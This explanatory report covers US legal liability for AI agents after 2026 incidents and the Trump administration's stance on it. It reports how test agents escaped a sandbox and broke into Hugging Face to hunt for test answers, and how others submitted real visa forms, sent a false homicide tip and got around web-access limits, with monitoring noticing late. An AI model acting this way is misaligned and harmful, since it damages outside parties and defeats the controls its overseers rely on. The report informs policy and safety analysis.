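# Legal liability as the Trump administration's means of enforcing AI safety

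## The incidents of 2026 and how the law assigns responsibility for harm

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts enforce through damages, fines or criminal penalties. In September and October 2026, senior members of the Trump administration argued that existing liability law should make AI companies act safely, with no new safety rules and no exemption from liability for the companies. The argument followed a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Agents being tested broke into or interfered with the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, although nobody had told them to. The loss from such an incident may fall on the developer that trained the model, the deployer (the business or person that put it to work), an insurer, or the victim, who bears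 it unless a court or a settlement shifts it to someone else.

The press calls such systems "rogue agents". Most of the debate about who should be held responsible for them stems from two disclosures, one by OpenAI in July 2026 and one by Anthropic in October.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform on which researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into parts of the platform's underlying systems. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym inside a closed-off computing environment. They got out onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach and explained that it had run the test without the safeguards that restrain its public models, to measure the most the models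 could do. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published later in the summer, the agents ran code on 41 of the server units that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its live systems along with some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, one as a relay and one to store data. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider damage to those services, and its own customers lost nothing. The July disclosure does not include a cost estimate for any of this. Much of the visible cost to Hugging Face was the staff time needed to contain the intrusion, replace credentials, reconstruct what had happened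 and write a report, which was 23 pages long by Fortune's count (2026).

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI knew about it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and on 20 July the company's staff contacted Hugging Face about some exposed credentials they had found. OpenAI realised only then that its test and the breach were connected, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also recounts. It went public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. The technical report followed in late August, when Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) summarised it. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team "discovered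 this anomalous activity internally", a generous description given that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

A lawyer would care more about what OpenAI knew beforehand than about any of these dates. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could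 have prompted it to respond sooner.

### Anthropic's disclosures in October

On 9 October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on cases in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

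The press named two of the agencies within hours. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent Philadelphia's police a fake tip about a homicide.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in the visa incident, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there. It did this 20 times, and every application was incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had never been compromised. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the model submitted one application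 in May and the other 19 in August, and that Anthropic notified officials in early October. No better source gives this split, but if the dates are right, the first application sat in a government system for about five months before anyone told the government where it came from.

The police tip is better documented. Anthropic had set one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Late on 18 July it landed on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about unsolved killings, and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to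 log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

The department flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The department told CBS News that Anthropic notified it on 7 October (*Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The public learned of the tip on 9 October, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

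Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This is a self-assessment, but statements from the police and the State Department support it for the two episodes in which those involved have been named. The other cases that Bot Mutiny describes are similar in scale: they involved a university's server, a local government's property map, and a state agency's database that the model queried without paying the agency's fee.

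Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. An outside evaluation partner built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a batch of transcripts. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A developer with that many transcripts depends on its search tools to find out what its agents did to outsiders.

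All these cases are simpler than the ones likely to come, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models for their own purposes. The developer and deployer were the same company, with at most a testing contractor also involved. When a customer deploys an agent and it gets into someone else's system, at least two companies will have reason to blame each other.

### Civil and criminal liability

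An AI agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison, and it owns nothing that a court could seize. Any legal action over harm it causes must therefore target a human being or a company.

The law assigns responsibility for harm mainly through criminal and civil liability. Suppose a drunk driver knocks down a cyclist. Under criminal liability, the state can prosecute the driver, who may go to prison or pay a fine to the state if it proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. Under civil liability, the cyclist can sue for the hospital bill, lost wages and broken bicycle, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Any money awarded, called damages, goes to the cyclist. The two cases can proceed at the same time, and the cyclist may win even if the prosecutor loses.

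Hugging Face would have to bring any civil claim over the July breach, and the government would have to bring any criminal charge. Some statutes allow both. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, carries criminal penalties and a limited right to sue, though it is hard to say how far it applies to an agent that acted without instructions.

A civil claim also needs a victim who wants to sue, and firms in the same industry often gain more from working together. In OpenAI's announcement of the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanks OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders. A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim does not want to sue.

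### Negligence

Most civil claims over accidents rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper will probably have to pay a customer who slips on a puddle left on the floor all morning, but probably not one who slips on a bottle dropped ten seconds earlier. The customer has to prove that the shopkeeper owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused the fall, and that the customer suffered a real loss.

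How much care is reasonable? American judges often reach for a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

If a $200 non-slip mat would have prevented a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury, the shopkeeper should have bought it, because the expected loss of $500 was more than the price of the mat.

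For OpenAI, B would be the cost of halting the tests or sealing them more tightly, mostly in lost research time. Hugging Face's lawyers would rest their case on P. They would cite the disallowed internet access in May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and the restart on 7 July, and argue that by then an escape was likely. OpenAI could point out that it had closed the weaknesses it knew about before restarting, and that the agents got out through one nobody had known of. Its technical report also calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, which makes it harder to say that anyone should have foreseen it. It isn't obvious who would win. It seems clear, though, that a developer that ran a similar test after July 2026 couldn't use that last argument, because it had notice of what could happen.

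In many US states, a victim who has suffered no injury or property damage also cannot recover financial losses through an ordinary negligence claim. If a careless lorry driver closes a bridge for a week, a café on the far side usually gets no compensation for the business it loses. This rule is hard to apply to the cost of cleaning up after a computer intrusion, and courts have treated such costs differently.

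### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the person responsible for harm pays even after taking reasonable care. In California, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the dog had never shown any sign that it might bite. Courts also apply strict liability to a short list of unusually dangerous activities, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. A contractor whose explosion cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if the contractor followed every rule in the manual.

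In a negligence case over the Hugging Face breach, the lawyers would spend years arguing over who at OpenAI saw which alert. Strict liability would remove most of that dispute, leaving causation and the amount of damages. It also makes a company pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which gives the company a reason to consider whether to carry on the activity at all, and how often. Strict liability applies to the use of explosives, but no settled rule extends it to running AI agents.

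Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. If a toaster catches fire, the injured person can sue the manufacturer even if they bought the toaster from a shop or, like a house guest, didn't buy it at all. The defect may be a fault in that one toaster (a loose wire), a flaw in the design (no cut-off switch) or a missing warning. The manufacturer is liable for the loose wire even if it was careful. For design and warnings, most states consider whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is close to a negligence test even though it is often called strict liability.

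Product liability law fits the 2026 incidents poorly. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never on sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, though on sale, ran in a stripped-down state that no customer would have received. The law fits better when a company sells an agent that causes harm while the buyer is using it, though courts must first decide whether software counts as a product.

### Intent

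A traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase at the airport, honestly believing it is their own, is not a thief, because theft requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. Most serious crimes have a mental element, and criminal codes commonly grade it by whether a person acted on purpose, knowingly, recklessly (aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway) or merely carelessly. Under civil law, the traveller may well have to pay for the suitcase if they lose it or refuse to give it back, even though they took it by mistake.

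Criminal law has a gap when an AI agent acts without instructions. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for someone to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. A person who typed Claude's message into the Philadelphia form could be prosecuted. American law also convicts companies of crimes, usually by attributing to the company what its employees did and knew in the course of their jobs. But nobody at Anthropic knew the message existed until ten weeks after it was sent, so there was no employee's knowledge to attribute to the company, and courts have no established way of treating whatever went on inside the model as a guilty mind.

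OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. People there wanted the agents to attack, though only inside the test, and by early July they knew that agents had broken through internal controls. That is not the same as knowing that the agents would break into outside systems. A prosecutor arguing recklessness would need evidence of what particular people thought about that risk in the first week of July.

### Rules before harm, damages after it

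The laws described so far apply after harm has occurred. The alternative is a rule that applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. For example, a health inspector can close a restaurant kitchen because the fridge is too warm, while a diner can sue after getting food poisoning. Both inspections and the threat of a lawsuit give the owner a reason to keep the fridge cold. Inspections cost money every year, even in kitchens that would have been clean anyway, and inspectors may check the wrong things. A lawsuit costs nothing until somebody falls ill, but it comes too late to prevent that illness.

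Damages also depend on the harm that occurred and take little account of near misses. A court would award next to nothing for twenty visa applications that nobody processed or a tip that went into a spam folder. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance, published in mid-October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies, that classifies such events differently. Under the guidance, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something serious that nobody asked for and that undermines its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The guidance has a separate category for near misses, but the visa filings seem to qualify as a full incident.

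The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* sets out the standard way of choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works well where the company understands the risk better than a regulator could, and where running a regulator would be expensive. It works badly where the harm could exceed everything the company owns, since nobody can collect the excess, and where the company may never be sued. AI developers know more about their agents than any government office does, which counts in favour of liability. The Philadelphia tip counts against it, because the model left the name and contact fields blank and the police did not know there was anyone to sue until Anthropic phoned them in October.

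## The administration's case for relying on existing liability law

Trump administration officials have stated their position on AI liability in testimony, interviews and social media posts, most of them in September 2026, rather than in a single document. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, collected these remarks and described them as a policy, the administration's "embrace of legal liability to enforce artificial intelligence safety". Bloomberg produced the report, and the trade publication Insurance Journal republished it on 14 October.

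### What Bessent, Sacks and Trump said

Most of the statements were replies to the AI industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading developers to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the idea.

Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee. *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked him what the administration was doing for AI safety. Bessent first described the Treasury's work since the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had prompted a meeting with bank chief executives in April. He then said that the government should not give the labs "a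 liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", and that the best way to guarantee safety was for the creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". When Vargas asked him to expand, Bessent called an exemption "a blank check" and urged both houses of Congress not to consider one.

This is probably not what the labs were asking for. Amodei's essay had requested a narrow antitrust waiver, which would leave everyone free to sue over harm, although OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would limit such suits. In the exchange with Vargas, Bessent did not say which law would make the creators liable or mention the businesses that deploy their models. The Treasury would probably have little part in enforcing such a law. "Our mandate is with the financial sector," Bessent told another committee member in an answer about the department's cybersecurity work.

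Bessent went further on CNBC on 21 September. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him imagining a lab employee who warns of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" while the lab asks the government to take over its liability. "And we will not do that," he said. He seems to have meant Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had publicly described the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade as low, but as much as 10%. Bessent also said that the Hugging Face breach was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". This was the most specific statement any senior official made about liability that month, because it tied a known incident to a known company. But it was not a legal claim, since an official can hold a company's managers responsible in the everyday sense without believing that a court would make them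 pay.

David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's AI adviser until he stepped down to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Eastland, Sacks, like Bessent, argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. His best-known contribution that September was a post on the 12th attacking the industry's motives. Wright (2026) reports in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that Sacks described companies as warning of human extinction while demanding their preferred regulations as a condition of slowing down, which he wrote "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system". The post gives a reason to distrust the companies' proposals, but it does not explain how a lawsuit would make an AI agent safer.

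Trump made the broader claim that the government already has all the power it needs. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that on 14 September he said the United States could already regulate and prosecute AI companies. Pringle quotes a post on Truth Social, his social network, in which Trump called that power "tremendous". In the same post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) led with that claim. Unlike a victim's ability to sue a company, which doesn't depend on who is president, a president's judgement protects people only while that president pays attention and chooses to act.

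Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, reports that in a second post, on 19 September, Trump promised to "watch over" the industry as it grew, said that the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle bad behaviour, and announced an "AI Force" for the purpose. It isn't certain whose bad behaviour he meant. Ma reads the post as hinting at law enforcement against the industry. In *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, published by Raw Story, an outlet hostile to Trump, Hampton (2026) takes the "BAD" actors to include opponents of AI and data centres, whom Trump had been calling traitors. The promise to watch over the industry favours Ma's reading, but the post is weak evidence that anyone will prosecute a developer.

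Eastland adds that Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. This probably refers to these two posts, in which Trump wrote in general terms about criminal power and the justice system. If so, "should intervene" is too strong, because Trump wrote that the government could intervene.

### The argument for liability

The officials' remarks were brief, but there is a serious argument behind them that economists have worked on for decades. If the people who control a risk expect their company to pay when things go wrong, they have a reason to use what they know to prevent harm. OpenAI chose to run its hacking test without the usual safeguards, and its on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the run continue. A regulator would have struggled to make either decision for the company.

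Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on better isolation for its tests, and that this would cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 4% to 1%. The expected saving is

(0.04 − 0.01) × $200 million = $6 million.

A developer that would have to pay for the whole $200 million accident will spend the $3 million on the precaution. If Congress caps its liability at $50 million, the precaution saves the developer only 0.03 × $50 million, or $1.5 million, and is no longer worth buying. The accident is then three percentage points more likely, and if it happens the victims bear $150 million of the loss. A complete exemption would leave them with all of it. The best reason for refusing a shield is that it would move the cost of accidents onto the public and weaken the developer's reason to prevent them.

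Another argument against new rules is that the large AI labs could shape them to their own advantage. Bessent told the committee that the country could not let these labs have "regulatory capture", which happens when the firms in an industry steer its regulation to benefit themselves. He was arguing for more American open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way to compete with China. A licensing scheme that cost every developer $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a company earning $20 million but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, so the larger company might welcome it. Some people outside the administration share this suspicion. Wright quotes Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, accusing the developers of using fears of doomsday to justify "a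 cartel of billionaire AI companies".

Liability law also has the advantage of already existing, and its duty to take reasonable care applies even to conduct that nobody predicted. A court can work out afterwards what that duty required. A legislator writing safety rules for AI agents at the start of 2026 would probably not have thought to cover a model that finds the real form when its practice form fails to load.

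The argument depends on the developer expecting to pay, which is its weakest assumption. Legal experts told Eastland that federal authorities may find today's cybersecurity and product liability laws too weak to use against harm by AI agents, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that "it remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Refusing to exempt the companies keeps their existing liability in place, but nobody knows how far it extends. In the example above, a developer that thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing in court would treat the $200 million accident as a $50 million one, and would skip the precaution just as if Congress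 had passed the cap.

Bessent's extinction example is also an odd one for his purposes. If AI killed everyone, there would be no plaintiffs, courts or money, so the prospect of damages gives a developer no further reason to avoid that outcome. Liability for smaller accidents can probably still help, because the precautions that prevent them often prevent large ones too, and a company that has paid damages for several escaped agents will contain its agents better. But this protection against extinction is indirect, and it requires that the smaller accidents come first and that somebody sues over them.

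Liability is easier on small companies than licensing would be, partly because it gives them less reason to be careful. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can lose no more than $5 million in court, however much damage its AI agent does.

### The warning of 9 October

Trump announced his "AI Force" on 4 October under the name Super Intelligence Force. The announcement came in the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC.

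Five days later Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The force responded in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act swiftly to remedy "any and all harm". It said it would not tolerate delay, inadequate corrections or a failure to take responsibility, but it did not specify the consequences for companies that failed to comply, as Eastland notes.

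A White House task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement, even one that reads like a legal order. Congress can create such a duty, and so can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so. A company that ignored the warning would have broken the law only if some other law already required it to report. It might still have reason to worry, since Ferguson's agency can sue companies and the federal government can cause them problems in other ways.

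Two of the demands also go beyond existing law, or at least beyond what a company could be sure of meeting. A duty to remedy "any and all harm" amounts to strict liability, whereas most accident claims rest on negligence. A company can disclose an incident "immediately" only if it has already found it, and most of the delay over the Philadelphia tip came before Anthropic knew that the tip existed. A government that wanted companies to find such incidents sooner would have to ask them to search their records more often, which would be a safety rule.

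There was also no proper system yet for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* on 16 October that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the force, would build one. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

### What the government has done

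By 6 December the administration had announced no prosecution or lawsuit over the incidents at Hugging Face, the State Department or the Philadelphia police, and had proposed no bill on AI liability. An executive order Trump signed in June contains a provision on criminal enforcement, but it predates the Hugging Face breach. His executive order of 29 September concerns terminology and directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence", or "AI", as far as the law allows. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, points out that the legal definition behind the new term is broad enough to cover many ordinary office tools.

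The administration's main agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and a group of AI chief executives signed in September. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump has called it "morally binding", no court will enforce it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) connects it with a call for rigorous internal controls to ensure that companies' technology works as planned and that they quickly find and fix problems. These promises concern how a company runs itself and would not settle who pays after an accident.

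The accord could still matter in court. When judges and juries decide what reasonable care requires, they often look at what the industry regards as good practice. A victim's lawyer could cite a commitment that a chief executive signed at the White House and ask why the company had not kept it. The company would answer that the pledge was voluntary, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

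The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Counted from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area is the closest to liability. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, has already argued for existing law over new rules.

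Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The force has 120 days to reach a view on what the government should do, but that deadline does not apply to the companies. Stan relays a Bloomberg report, based on a White House account, that the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. That is consistent with the position that existing law is enough, but a group with four months to settle the question is unlikely to have settled it at the first meeting.

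In early November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the White House task force despite the similar name. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is its main link to the White House task force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. On 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It deals with compliance programmes, which are the rules, training and checks a company uses to try to keep within the law. Prosecutors consider the quality of these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company.

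The nine-page memorandum is the nearest thing to an official statement of how existing criminal law applies to AI agents, and it is much more cautious than the October warning. "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," Blanche wrote. A company cannot escape criminal liability by handing a task to an AI system, but the system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors must still identify people who took part with the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowledge or, for some offences, wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the facts). Under most statutes, poor controls do not necessarily prove that state of mind. Robinson notes an exception for the Bank Secrecy Act, which deals with money laundering, and a footnote on the civil tools prosecutors also have, such as the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the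 government.

Some of the memorandum could change what companies do. Blanche told prosecutors to ask what a company allowed its AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Telling an agent to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a programme works. Prosecutors should also check whether the company's records reliably show what instructions people gave and what the system did. For example, if a company chose zero data retention, under which a model's supplier does not store what customers type or what the model produces, prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks. That gives companies a reason to keep the evidence that any liability claim would need, including a claim against them.

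Blanche wrote that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and finding a problem early and reporting it counts in the company's favour. The Department of Justice (2026) presented the guidance partly as a way to encourage businesses to adopt AI. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it would "provide predictability in how the Department will assess corporate compliance with applicable law". That predictability is useful to a careful company, and the guidance is fairly reassuring for a developer whose agent escaped in a way that nobody there expected.

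### Conflicts with the administration's other policies

Six months before Bessent's testimony, the White House was asking Congress to limit liability. On 20 March 2026 it published a framework for AI legislation with more than two dozen recommendations. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) quotes the recommendation that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so that companies face one light national standard and "not 50 discordant ones". The White House also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, and recommended barring states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law.

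The advice against open-ended liability conflicts less with Bessent's position than it seems to. It appears in a sentence about vague standards for "permissible content", so the drafters were probably thinking of lawsuits over what chatbots say. SiliconANGLE reads it more broadly, as a call to limit technology firms' liability for AI-related risks in general. On either reading, the White House was asking Congress not to create new liability, which is consistent with opposing an exemption from existing liability.

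The recommendation on third parties is harder to reconcile with Bessent's September principle. If a criminal used a commercial model to break into a hospital's computers, Bessent's principle implies that the model's creator should be liable for what it built. Under the March recommendation, the hospital's state could not penalise the creator for the criminal's conduct. The hospital might still be able to sue, depending on whether Congress treated damages as a penalty. This conflict arises only when a third party misuses a model. The recommendation would not have protected OpenAI when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, because no third party was misusing them.

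Overriding state law is hard to reconcile with relying on existing liability law to make AI companies act safely, because negligence and product liability in the United States are mainly state law. The March framework would let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, against AI companies, and Hugging Face could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. But courts may well disagree about how negligence applies to AI agents, and a state legislature could settle the matter with a statute, such as one requiring developers to pay for break-ins by agents they are testing. That statute would be a state AI law, and the companies would call it an undue burden.

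The administration had not abandoned this part of the framework by November. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reports that the department's new task force absorbed the unit that sues states over their AI laws. The task force will also lead AI prosecutions. It could therefore try to hold a developer responsible in one case while asking a judge in another to strike down a law that makes developers responsible. The administration could coherently defend this by saying that it wants general law enforced and special AI laws removed, but that defense works only if general law turns out to be good enough.

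The administration has also used powers unrelated to liability. Ma notes that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the Defense Department tried to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, an attempt a judge later ruled illegal. The export restrictions support Trump's claim that the government has real power over AI companies, though the ruling shows that this power has limits. Neither measure required anyone to prove harm or compensated a victim. If the "tremendous" power consists of measures like these, it is closer to discretionary regulation by officials than to the system of damages Bessent described.

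Bessent said on CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to." That is true of each company acting alone, but less clearly true of all of them acting together, as Amodei had proposed. On 18 September a group of customers sued AI companies in a federal court in California, alleging that their agreement to coordinate a slowdown broke antitrust law and would reduce the value of AI subscriptions. Three days earlier, Ferguson had said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the industry's calls for an antitrust waiver. There is good reason for suspicion, since competitors who agree to do less usually benefit at their customers' expense. But existing law exposes companies to a lawsuit for slowing down together, and the administration has shown little interest in changing that.

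Officials have also named different parties as responsible. Bessent spoke of "the creators". In the Justice Department's December announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its task force, said that "companies and individuals that deploy or utilize SI must do so responsibly". The guidance covers developers too, so Bessent and Weiss may not disagree. Still, their statements leave unclear whether the developer or the business would be responsible if an agent the business had just bought broke into a supplier's network.

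Trump softened his comments on AI rules in November but did not settle on a new policy. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Both remarks are compatible with relying on liability, and also with modest safety rules. They are harder to reconcile with his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needed was the president.

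## What AI developers have asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for different things, although Bessent has claimed that the AI labs as a group want a liability exemption. OpenAI backed a state bill that would have blocked many claims over very large accidents. Anthropic wanted permission to discuss safety with its competitors, and circulated a draft federal bill that would mostly preserve claims for damages.

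### Anthropic's antitrust waiver

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Next, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In a sentence about the second step that Wright quotes, Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions but did "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

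The request is for a waiver from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, to cover discussions about safety. The sentence does not specify which kinds of discussion, or whether the waiver would also cover an agreement to slow down.

An antitrust waiver is different from an exemption from liability for harm. Suppose two rival ferry companies agree that neither will sail in a gale. Passengers might complain that the companies had conspired to cut service, and an antitrust waiver would protect the companies from that complaint. If one of the ferries sails anyway and sinks, the families of the drowned can still sue its owner. A liability exemption would block the families' claim but leave the agreement open to an antitrust challenge.

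Bessent was talking about liability for what the labs build, and Amodei's waiver would not affect that. Bessent's phrase fits the waiver only in one narrow sense, which is that a full waiver would stop customers from suing for three times the money they lose through an illegal agreement between competitors.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing between rivals. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared findings on how agents escape from tests, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well approve. If they agreed to release new models half as often, they would look much more like a cartel restricting supply. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree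 to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from joint safety testing that is plainly beneficial.

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently believe a waiver was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Wright. The report also said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. OpenAI and Amodei may not actually disagree, because sharing safety research is probably already lawful, while a binding speed limit probably isn't.

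Both companies' public statements soon became the basis for a lawsuit by four customers over the proposed slowdown, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint includes Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together, they give the impression that one company knew the plan was legally doubtful and the other meant to go ahead regardless. That is unfair to both if the talks have been only about safety research, but it shows why a cautious lawyer would want the waiver first.

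The people who would have to grant the request reacted badly to it. Ferguson, whose FTC shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, was openly suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and suggest another way to structure the talks. These objections are about competition and would apply equally if AI agents had never harmed anyone.

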